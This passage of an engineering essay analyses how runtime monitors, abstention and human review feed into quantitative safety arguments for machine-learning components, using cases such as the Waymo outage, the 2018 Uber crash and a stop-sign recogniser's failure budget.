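Self-driving taxis combine two of these responses. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that they generally stop when unsure and ask for remote help. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the fleet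 to pull over. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator handles each car separately.

The cars all asked for help at once because they had the same problem. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If an outage produces 1,000 requests an hour, 400 cars are waiting after the first hour, and the last of them will wait 40 minutes. Staffing for the average number of flags therefore isn't enough. Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars about outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue, but the cars then cross more junctions without a human check, which requires evidence that this is safe.

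### An alarm budget

Suppose a component fails on 1 in 1,000 outputs, and a detector flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the detector flags 0.9 failures and 50 correct outputs on average. That makes about 51 flags, of which about 1 is real. In general, if *p* is the failure rate, *r* the share of failures flagged and *f* the share of correct outputs flagged,

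share of flags that are real = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

| Failures per 1,000 outputs | Failures flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Flags per 1,000 outputs | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 51 | 1 in 57 |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 50 | 1 in 557 |

For half of the flags to mark real failures, the detector must wrongly flag correct outputs about as rarely as the component fails. In the last row, the component has been improved to fail a tenth as often, but the number of flags hardly changes, and each one is only a tenth as likely to mark a real failure.

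Zoppi and colleagues propose reporting two figures for a classifier that abstains: the share of its errors that it withholds, and the share of withheld outputs that were errors. In the first row, these are 90% and 1.8%. A developer who reports only the 90% makes the detector look much more useful than it is.

The budget also determines which responses are practical. A reviewer who needs two minutes per flag can check 240 in an eight-hour day, which is enough for the flags from about 4,700 outputs. A car camera that takes ten images a second produces that many outputs in eight minutes, so a person can't review its flags and the car has to respond automatically. If the car braked at every flag, it would brake every two seconds on average. Engineers can require a flag to persist over several images before the car responds, which removes isolated false alarms, but a car travelling at 45 mph covers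 20 metres during each second of delay.

### How people handle the flags

Reviewers miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 paper on checking clinical notes, cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. If a reviewer catches a share *h* of the real failures among the flags, the rate of failures that still get through is

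*p*(1 − *rh*).

In the example, a perfect reviewer would reduce failures from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who caught a third of the flagged errors, matching the physicians' catch rate, would reduce failures only to 0.7. The physicians checked whole messages without flags, so their rate may not apply elsewhere, but an engineer who assumes that *h* is 1 still needs evidence.

Scrutiny may also decline with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code. However,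 the AI-written code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That is suggestive, but reviewers would also write fewer comments on better code.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. The paper also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system will need.

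Hospitals have the longest experience with heavy alarm loads. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. One hospital's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant. The hospital replaced it with a more selective version that produced 75% fewer alerts. In a British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and didn't follow them over time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the differences.

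Even careful reviewers can have a high override rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may be a justified response to a duplicate or irrelevant alert. In the alarm budget above, a perfect reviewer would override 98% of the flags. The share of real failures that reviewers catch matters more, and an operator can measure it by planting known errors among the flags.

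Planted errors may also counteract the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that this effect can make reviewers' mistakes correlated, because they all see the same low rate of real cases. A second reviewer then adds less protection than if the mistakes were independent. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time.

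### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
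| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it didn't identify that she was crossing the road. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The changing classification was a sign that the software could not reliably identify the object, but the design did not use it as a flag.

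A flag would have left the car enough time to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.7 seconds before the crash, after the classification had alternated several times. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. Braking fully at every change of classification might have caused many false alarms, but slowing down would have caused little disruption and left more time to identify the pedestrian.

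The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the software didn't alert her. She had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Uber had previously removed a second operator from its test cars, and the NTSB found that this had increased the demands on the remaining one.

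The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was off during self-driving tests. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's sensors and Volvo's radars could have interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes and to brake hard even when braking can no longer prevent a collision. Uber also brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

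### Guards with and without learned perception

Volvo's braking system could have acted as a guard, a separate component that checks an output or action at run time and can override it. Guards are central to a disagreement about where the evidence for an AI system's safety should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby call the two positions trustworthiness and dependability. People who favor trustworthiness look for evidence about the model itself, through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Those who favor dependability assume that the model will sometimes fail, and rely on simpler components around it that engineers can examine and assure by conventional methods.

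Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability because they don't think engineers can yet understand learned components well enough. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge engineers to aim for the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

A guard works best when it needs no machine learning. One example is an unmanned aircraft flown by an AI system, which counts as safe while it stays inside a geofence, a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. The claim that the aircraft stays within its airspace then doesn't depend on the AI system's failure rate. But the guard supports only that claim, and two aircraft inside the same block could still collide. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard sufficient, such as by giving an autonomous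 shuttle bus its own isolated track.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. Engineers can write conventional software that uses physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, but the check needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from learned perception. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the check will not account for her either.

A simpler guard could detect obstacles without machine learning and brake. However, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. When the American Automobile Association tested current emergency braking systems, they prevented some rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on crashes at junctions. The guard may also brake so often that the car becomes unpleasant or dangerous to drive behind.

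Nuclear plants handle this problem with several layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits while it keeps running, and an assured shutdown system guarantees a safe shutdown if the others fail. The limitation system doesn't need strong assurance, because its job is to make disruptive shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect an unidentified obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that treats the box the same way could change lanes earlier, so the guard wouldn't need to brake.

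Neither position is enough for a car on public roads. Without learned perception, a guard can't recognise every hazard, but adding it means relying on evidence about a learned model, which the dependability position tries to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are needed and that designs lie on a spectrum between them. The dependability approach has the practical advantage of making engineers state exactly which claims depend on the model. The effect of detection on the overall failure rate is part of the safety argument that combines these claims.

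### Components that fail together

A confidence score comes from the same image, features and training as the answer it describes. If dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian, the features used to compute the score contain no trace of her either, and "road clear" may get a high score. Separate software can have the same weakness. In Or's warehouse example, an outdated map shows a clear aisle. The planner proposes a shortcut, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. The instruction also passes its check, since moving to a pallet is not harmful in itself. No component checks whether the map still matches the aisle.

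The usual way to avoid shared failures is diversity, which means using components with different sensors, designs or training data. If two components each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million cases. But if those same failures all occur in the hardest 0.1% of cases, each component fails in 10% of those cases. Even if their failures are independent within the hard cases, both fail together in 1% of them, or once in 100,000 cases overall, which is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent across all cases.

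Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. But it is hard to show how much diversity helps a particular system, because testing for such rare simultaneous failures takes as long as testing for any other very low failure rate. They also doubt that engineers will run out of hard cases. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which dragged them along the road. Two perception systems from different suppliers could both lack any example of this in their training data.

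An engineer can therefore claim a modest benefit from diversity, but needs evidence from the hard cases to claim more. One way to get that evidence is to measure how often the second component fails on cases where the first has failed.

### Robot policies that abstain

Some robot control systems generate several candidate movements, score them and carry out the best one, even if all of them are unsafe. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, added an option to abstain. They tested it on simulated robots picking up objects such as ketchup bottles, and counted a movement as unsafe mainly when its contact force exceeded a limit based on expert demonstrations.

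The first two signals tested were the policy's confidence in the chosen movement and the disagreement among the candidates, both of which the policy provides without extra computation. Neither was useful. Their rank correlations with unsafe movements were −0.05 and −0.01, but both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise the system had added to create the candidates. This noise made the candidates disagree, so their disagreement measured how much noise had been added. When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead, the signals carried some information about safety, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.20.

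A separate small network, trained to predict unsafe movements from camera images and the proposed action, did better. With a target of 5%, it reduced the unsafe share of executed movements from 8.6% to 3.1% while accepting 80% of proposed movements. Out of 1,000 decisions, the robot would abstain about 200 times and avoid about 61 of 86 unsafe movements. About 3 in 10 abstentions were therefore necessary, even though the network also rejected about 15% of safe movements. The share of necessary abstentions is much higher than in the alarm budget because unsafe movements were common.

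The threshold comes from conformal risk control, which can't guarantee a rate of unsafe executions below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration cases. Even if none of those cases led to an unsafe execution, the next one might, which would make the rate over all *n* + 1 cases 1/(*n* + 1). This calibration floor is 0.013 with 75 cases and 0.0027 with 375. When Singh and colleagues set a target of 0.01 in their smaller experiment, the robot typically abstained every time. The stop-sign target of 0.002 would require at least 499 calibration images, and a target of 10⁻⁹ would require about a billion. With a separate threshold for each task, a target of 5% requires at least 19 cases per task.

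Meeting the floor doesn't ensure that a particular robot meets the target. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the 5% limit held in only 86% of random splits of the data. Singh and colleagues also describe the guarantee as a limit on the share of executed movements that are unsafe, but their rule limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, which is the marginal limit in Bai and Jin's terms. At an acceptance rate of 80%, a marginal limit of 5% allows up to 6.25% of executed movements to be unsafe.

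In the simulation, a robot that abstains can do nothing. Singh and colleagues expect a fallback policy to take over on a real robot, but they haven't tested one. The right fallback will depend on what the robot is doing when it abstains. For example, a robot holding a glass bottle over a hard floor can't safely let go.

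## Combining both kinds of evidence in one safety argument

Testing gives the recogniser's failure rate and the share of failures that its signal flags. Neither figure alone shows that the car meets its target. Kläs and colleagues combine both figures with an estimate of how often the car leaves its operating domain. Their calculation counts flagged failures as harmless, so it is valid only if the car responds safely to the flag.

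### Deriving the sum

The target limits undetected failures as a share of all the stop signs the car encounters. Four numbers determine this share:

- *p* is the recogniser's failure rate inside the operating domain.
- *d* is the share of those failures that the signal flags.
- *o* is the share of stop signs that the car encounters outside the domain.
- *e* is the share of those outside encounters that some check catches.

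The derivation has four steps.

1. The car encounters a share 1 − *o* of the signs inside the domain and misses a share *p* of them. These misses are *p*(1 − *o*) of all signs.
2. The signal flags a share *d* of the misses, which leaves *p*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*).
3. As before, every output outside the domain counts as a failure. This adds *o*.
4. A check catches a share *e* of the outside encounters, which leaves *o*(1 − *e*).

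Every encounter is either inside or outside the domain, so the two remainders add up:

undetected failure rate ≤ *p*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*) + *o*(1 − *e*).

The multiplication requires *p* and *d* to describe the same recogniser and the same mix of conditions. It does not assume that the signal and the recogniser fail independently, because *d* is the share of the recogniser's failures that the signal flags.

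Kläs and colleagues print *p*(1 − *o* − *d*), but the correct expression is *p*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*). Their version subtracts flagged failures as if every encounter were inside the domain, so the result is too low by *p* × *o* × *d*. For the stop-sign numbers, this error is about 0.0000003, or 0.02% of the target. It would matter for a component that often leaves its domain. With *o* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, their version gives zero undetected failures inside the domain however bad the recogniser is, while the correct figure is 0.09*p*.

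### The stop-sign numbers

The target is 0.002 at a confidence level of 99.99%. Rearranging the sum gives the highest failure rate that the recogniser may have:

*p* ≤ [0.002 − *o*(1 − *e*)] / [(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*)].

Kläs and colleagues suppose that *o* is 0.0005, based on records of where the fleet has driven, recorded images and how often signs have changed. For *d*, they suppose the signal flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, though the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is only 30%. For *e*, they suppose half of the outside encounters happen because the car has left Germany and a GPS check detects 99% of those, which gives 0.495.

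| Evidence in the argument | Highest allowed *p* | Approximate number of misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Test only, with no use outside the domain | 0.0020 | 150 |
| With outside use (*o* = 0.0005) | 0.0015 | 105 |
| With the signal as well (*d* = 0.30) | 0.0021 | 160 |
| With the GPS check as well (*e* = 0.495) | 0.0025 | 190 |

Allowing for the times the car leaves its domain uses up a quarter of the target. The signal and the GPS check more than offset this, so a recogniser that would fail on its test results alone can pass.

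Label errors reduce these figures. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, Kläs and colleagues subtract 0.001 from each figure, which lowers the last limit to 0.0015. This assumes that the signal also flags 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels, which nobody has measured. If it flags none of them, the limit falls to about 0.0011.

The sum also has no term for false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring a monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability. The sum covers only the first two, so the argument needs a separate claim about the acceptance rate.

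### Changing one number at a time

Without the GPS check, a recogniser with a failure rate of 0.0021 meets the target only because of the signal. If the signal stopped working and *d* fell to 0, undetected failures would rise to about 0.0026 and the claim would fail. A recogniser with a failure rate of 0.0015 would still meet the target. An engineer can therefore make the argument less dependent on the signal by using a better recogniser.

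Improving the recogniser cannot make up for too much use outside the domain. If *o* were 0.004 and *e* stayed at 0.495, undetected failures outside the domain would be 0.00202 of all encounters. That alone would exceed the target, even if the recogniser never missed a sign inside the domain.

*e* might not stay at 0.495. If the authorities redesigned some German signs, *o* could rise from 0.0005 to 0.004. If the GPS check caught none of the new cases, *e* would fall to about 0.06 and the outside part of the sum would rise to nearly 0.0038. Kläs and colleagues treat *o* as a number that grows over time, so the argument is valid only for a limited time. With *p* = 0.0021, *d* = 0.30 and *e* = 0.495, the claim holds until *o* reaches about 0.001.

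The sum also shows that excluding a difficult condition from the domain weakens the safety argument unless the system can reliably detect that condition. Suppose 1% of stop signs appear in fog, and the recogniser misses 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest. With fog inside the domain, its failure rate is 0.0015. If the manufacturer declares fog outside the domain but the car can't detect it, every foggy encounter counts as a failure and the total rises to 0.011. Excluding fog would give a better result than including it only if a sensor caught more than 95% of the foggy encounters.

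### When the failure rate and the flagged share change together

The share of failures that a monitor flags depends on which failures occur. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor flags an image as out-of-distribution if simple properties, such as brightness and saturation, fall outside the range in the training data. Another flags an output if values inside the network differ from those recorded for correct detections. Dario and colleagues tested both on ordinary simulated images and then on artificially damaged copies.

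| Images | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs flagged by the image monitor | Wrong outputs flagged by the internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% |
| Severe brightness change | 61% | 100% | 34% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 6% |

In severe noise, the network failed four times as often as on ordinary images, while the internal monitor flagged less than a third of its usual share. An engineer who took *d* = 0.20 from the ordinary images would be wrong about both factors. The image monitor caught every failure in severe noise, but only because it rejected every image. The percentages won't transfer to a car, because the images are synthetic and the network fails far too often for real use, but they show that *p* and *d* can get worse together.

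Combining monitors raises a similar problem. Dario and colleagues added a monitor that checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for an approach. On ordinary images, the three monitors individually flagged 23%, 20% and 20% of the failures. Adding these gives 63%, and treating the monitors as independent gives 51%, but together they flagged 48%. They also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. The safe way to find *d* for several monitors is to run them together and count the failures that at least one flags.

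Improving the recogniser can also make the signal worse. Suppose the recogniser misses 200 signs in testing and the signal flags 85 of those misses. Developers retrain the recogniser, and it now finds exactly those 85 signs, perhaps because they were already near the decision threshold. The signal didn't flag any of the remaining 115 misses, so *d* is now 0 and the number of undetected failures hasn't changed. Combining the new failure rate with the old *d* of 0.30 would give an undetected failure rate of 0.0008 instead of 0.00115.

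Components can also share a cause of failure unrelated to images. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. If a computer fault disabled both the signal and the GPS check for a random 1% of driving, *d* would fall only from 0.30 to 0.297. The same fault would do much more harm if it tended to occur in heavy rain, when the recogniser fails most.

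### Several bounds and one confidence level

Each bound in the sum can be wrong. If the bounds on *p* and *d* each hold with 99.99% confidence, the chance that at least one fails is up to 0.02%, so the joint confidence level is 99.98%. The reduction hardly matters here, but three bounds at 95% could leave a joint level of 85%. Engineers can restore the intended level by dividing the permitted chance of error among the bounds, as they do when testing several thresholds.

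The estimates of *o* and *e* are harder to include in the confidence level. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually can't establish *o*, and that experts should make their estimates pessimistic enough to fit the stated level. But a level of 99.99% allows one wrong bound in 10,000, and no expert has a record of 10,000 comparable estimates to check. If there is a 1% chance that *o* is really 0.004, that chance is a hundred times the 0.01% chance of error allowed in the statistical test. It is more accurate to report 99.99% for the test results alone and list the values of *o* and *e* as assumptions.

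Bounding *p* and *d* separately also wastes evidence. Suppose the recogniser misses 200 of 100,000 signs and the signal flags 85 of those misses. The upper bound on *p* is about 0.0026 and the lower bound on *d* is 0.30. Adding the outside part brings the total to 0.0021, so the system does not meet the requirement.

The engineer could instead count the 115 undetected failures directly. The upper bound on their rate is 0.0016 at 99.99% confidence, and adding the outside part gives 0.0019, so the same system passes on the same data. This method needs only one statistical bound and accounts for any dependence between the recogniser and the signal on those images.

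The separate figures still help in finding the weak part of a system and deciding how much depends on the signal. The direct count is better for the final claim whenever testers can run the recogniser and the signal together.

### Why a GPS check counts and a learned detector does not

Kläs and colleagues recommend using a learned out-of-distribution detector to catch use outside the domain, but they don't give it a value for *e*. Measuring *e* requires a representative sample of encounters outside the domain, and developers only have one from inside. They can use that sample to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. They can also compare how well two detectors do on collections of unfamiliar images, but this doesn't show what share of real encounters outside the domain either would catch.

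For the GPS check, the boundary is a line on a map. Engineers can measure how often the receiver puts the car on the correct side of it, and fleet records help them estimate how often cars cross it. The check still covers only part of the boundary, so its value is 0.495 instead of 0.99. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors like the one in their aircraft experiment because such monitors follow explicit rules. However, their monitor had a similar gap. The declared domain also required clear daylight and good weather, which the monitor couldn't check because the dataset had no weather records.

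A detector's accuracy can also give a false impression of safety. In their review of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) found that some researchers equate unfamiliar inputs with unsafe ones. A system can handle an unfamiliar input safely, and a detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of unfamiliar road sign. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may hardly appear in the training data.

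A large enough representative test will include misses of rare signs inside the domain, and testers can count how many of them the learned detector flags. Those flags can contribute to *d*. The detector can therefore have a measured value for failures inside the domain but none for use outside it.

### A guarantee for each region of inputs

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a neural network can't provide the necessary guarantee on its own, so engineers should seek a guarantee for the network and a monitor together. The proposed monitor groups earlier inputs by the network's internal features and encloses each group in a box. Positive boxes contain inputs the network handled correctly, and negative boxes contain inputs it got wrong. The monitor accepts the network's output if the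 new input's features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.

Bensalem and colleagues want two statistical guarantees. One limits the error rate inside each box, and the other concerns how many future inputs will fall into boxes the monitor can assess. They leave combining the two for future work.

A simple combination is possible if the system flags everything outside the positive boxes. The rate of undetected failures inside the domain is then at most

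Σ over positive boxes (share of inputs in the box × limit on the error rate in the box).

If the error rate in every box is below 0.002, so is the overall error rate. With 100 boxes and a joint confidence level of 99.99%, each box needs a bound at 99.9999%, which takes about 6,900 failure-free images per box, or 690,000 in all. A single bound on the overall error rate takes about 4,600. Testers should also use new images, because the developers drew the positive boxes around outputs they already knew were correct.

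In return, a low error rate in an easy region can't offset a high one in a difficult region. The guarantee still depends on the operating domain, because a picture of a French sign may have features that fall in a positive box. Kläs and colleagues' outside term is therefore still needed.

Bensalem and colleagues also explain that the analysis of the whole car can use a limit on the recogniser's average failure rate if the recogniser's failures are unrelated to those of other components. But if the failures are related, as when the recogniser and the car's map both fail on newly installed signs, the analysis needs claims about the particular input.

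### Doubts about the evidence itself

The sum can be correct while the numbers in it are unreliable. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use an existing scheme that sorts such doubts into three kinds, which an assessor can apply to the claim that *d* is at least 0.30:

- **Context.** Does "inside the operating domain" mean the same thing for the test images as it does on the road?
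- **Evidence.** Were the 200 misses typical of those in real use, and did the testers label them correctly?
- **Inference.** If the signal flags a miss, does the car in fact stop?

Burton and Herd find that out-of-distribution detectors have problems of all three kinds. Developers struggle to define what counts as an unfamiliar input, such inputs are rare, and it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity caused a particular error. They suggest dedicated tests with synthetic images, and experiments on how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they lead to errors. The dedicated tests would improve the evidence, but they would not give a representative estimate of *e* because testers would choose the synthetic images.

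Some researchers try to quantify these doubts. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) trained a network to recognise German traffic signs, and it found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. They expressed this result in Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. The test gave a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

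Herd and Burton then reduced the belief according to how far they trusted the measurement. If *t* is the degree of trust and *b* the original belief, the new belief is *t* × *b*, and the amount removed from belief and disbelief is added to uncertainty. After an adjustment for the network's calibration, the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 94% to 99.4%. They also varied how many of the possible combinations of driving conditions they assumed the dataset covered. With 10% of the combinations missing, the lower end of the interval fell to 70%. They conclude that a safety assessment should assume a detection rate of at most 94%.

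The adjustment for calibration is hard to justify, because testers found the 98% by counting right and wrong answers, and the count would be the same if the confidence scores were badly calibrated. Missing conditions are a problem, but the coverage measure gives every combination equal weight, so a combination absent from the data, such as snow and night fog, counts as much as any other even though it may be extremely rare on the road. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how well their intervals reflect the statistical uncertainty.

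Kläs and colleagues' approach to missing conditions is cruder than Subjective Logic but gives a usable bound. If untested conditions make up 0.05% of encounters, they can add at most 0.0005 to the probability of failure. Subjective Logic is better for showing an assessor which claims have weak support than for proving that a system meets a numerical target.

The numbers in a safety argument rest on judgements that cannot be tested statistically, such as whether the domain description is complete. Burton and Herd conclude that a good argument needs both the numbers and the judgements. They think a convincing argument may be possible if either the environment or the learned system is well understood, but they see no way to make one with current methods if both are poorly understood.

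### When a signal earns credit

*CUBICS* (2026) observes that monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, without quantifying confidence in a failure probability. Someone therefore has to test a monitor before its reports can support a value for *d* or *e* in the calculation.

Kläs and colleagues' assurance case can include monitors that lack such a value. It has two branches, one to show that the component meets its numerical target and the other to show that the developers have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second branch matters even when the first succeeds, because a loose target could otherwise excuse developers from fixing faults they could easily remove.

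This suggests three levels of credit.

| Credit | When a signal earns it | How the argument uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Testers have measured the share of relevant failures or outside encounters that it catches | A lower bound goes into the sum as *d* or *e* |
| Supporting | There is good reason to think it helps, but no measured share for the event in question | It counts as 0 in the sum and appears only in the branch about reasonable precautions |
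| None | Nothing shows that it helps with this event, or the system can't act on it in time | The argument leaves it out |

Numerical credit should require all of the following:

- Testers can decide for each case whether the event occurred. "The recogniser missed a stop sign" meets this condition, but "the image was unusual" does not.
- The sample is representative of that event in real use. If part of the estimate depends on experts, as with the GPS check, the argument states their assumptions and uses a pessimistic value.
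- The tests use new data and exactly the recogniser, signal and threshold that will be in the car.
- If the flagged share varies between conditions, the argument uses the lowest value or gives evidence of how common each condition is. *CUBICS* warns that a system may not know for certain which condition it is in, so a threshold that changes in rain also needs evidence that the car detects rain.
- The response works. If the car responds safely to only 90% of flagged misses, a *d* of 0.30 becomes 0.27.

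Under this rule, the GPS check gets numerical credit for border crossings but none for redesigned signs. A softmax score gets numerical credit for ordinary misses if testers have counted how many of them it flags. It gets none for attacks that put stickers on signs unless tests or proofs cover those attacks. A learned out-of-distribution detector gets supporting credit for use outside the domain.

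The credit given to a signal can also depend on the claim it supports. A warning that reaches a remote operator after 30 seconds can't help a car that is already at the junction, but a warning with the same delay may help a hospital that reviews scans the next day.

### Laying out the argument

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual building blocks. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material that establishes facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the stop-sign recogniser, the top claim could be:

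"Up to the stated review date, the recogniser misses fewer than 2 in 1,000 stop signs without a warning."

The table lists the claims that support it, and the last column gives defeaters, which are reasons a claim or its evidence might be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence | Value | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is strict enough for the whole car | Hazard analysis and fault tree | 0.002 | The recogniser and the map fail on the same signs |
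| The recogniser misses few signs inside the domain | Test on new, representative images | *p* ≤ 0.00249 | The test has too few images from bad weather |
| The signal flags enough of the misses | Count of flagged misses on the same images | *d* ≥ 0.30 | The developers retrained the recogniser after the count |
| The car rarely encounters signs outside the domain | Fleet records, history of sign changes and expert estimates | *o* ≤ 0.0005 | The authorities introduce a new design |
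| The GPS check catches enough of the outside encounters | Receiver tests and records of border crossings | *e* ≥ 0.495 | Most outside encounters happen within Germany |
| The car responds safely to every warning | Tests of braking and of the fallback | Every flagged case | The warning arrives too late to stop |
| The test data are sound | Sampling records and repeated labelling | Label errors added to *p* | Labellers overlook the same half-hidden signs as the recogniser |
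| The car runs the software that the testers tested | Version records and tests on the car's own computer | No number | Developers compressed the network to fit that computer |

With these values the sum is just under 0.002, so there is almost no margin. If any value is slightly worse, the top claim fails unless another value is better than its bound. If testers count undetected failures directly, one limit of about 0.00175 replaces the rows for *p* and *d*.

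The last row comes from Burton and Herd's layout, which includes several claims that are assumed in the sum. A network may give slightly different results on the car's computer because that computer rounds numbers differently or developers removed parts of the network to save memory. Burton and Herd also ask for evidence that the software tools used to train and install the network did not introduce errors.

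An assessor goes through the defeaters one by one. For each one, the developers give evidence against it, lower the value it affects, or leave it in the argument as an open doubt. Herd and Burton describe an earlier method that scores a claim by the number of defeaters resolved, such as three out of five. That score is not a 60% chance that the claim is true, because a single unresolved defeater may be enough to make it false. For example, if the warning arrives too late to stop, the flags prevent nothing, and *d* must be 0 in the sum, however well the signal did in testing.

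## Keeping the argument valid in service

The safety argument for the stop-sign recogniser depends on numbers that engineers measured before release or experts estimated. These numbers can go out of date as roads, weather and software change. Once a fleet is driving, its records can show which numbers still hold.

### Pooling the signals from a fleet

Although each flag concerns one image, the share of outputs flagged across a fleet shows whether conditions resemble those in the tests. If the signal flagged 1% of outputs in testing and flags 3% in one city, conditions there may differ, and the batch tests for distribution shift can show whether the increase is more than chance. A falling flag rate can also be a problem, because the signal may have stopped working.

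Confidence scores can also be pooled to check whether they are still calibrated. If a random sample of 1,000 accepted outputs has an average score of 99%, about 10 of them should be wrong. If reviewers find 25 errors, the scores are almost certainly no longer calibrated, because the chance of finding 25 or more would otherwise be less than 1 in 10,000.

Overrides need to be sorted by type before they are counted, because they can indicate different errors. A reviewer who dismisses a flag may be correcting a false alarm, while a safety driver who brakes for a stop sign when the car has raised no flag has probably caught a failure that the system did not detect.

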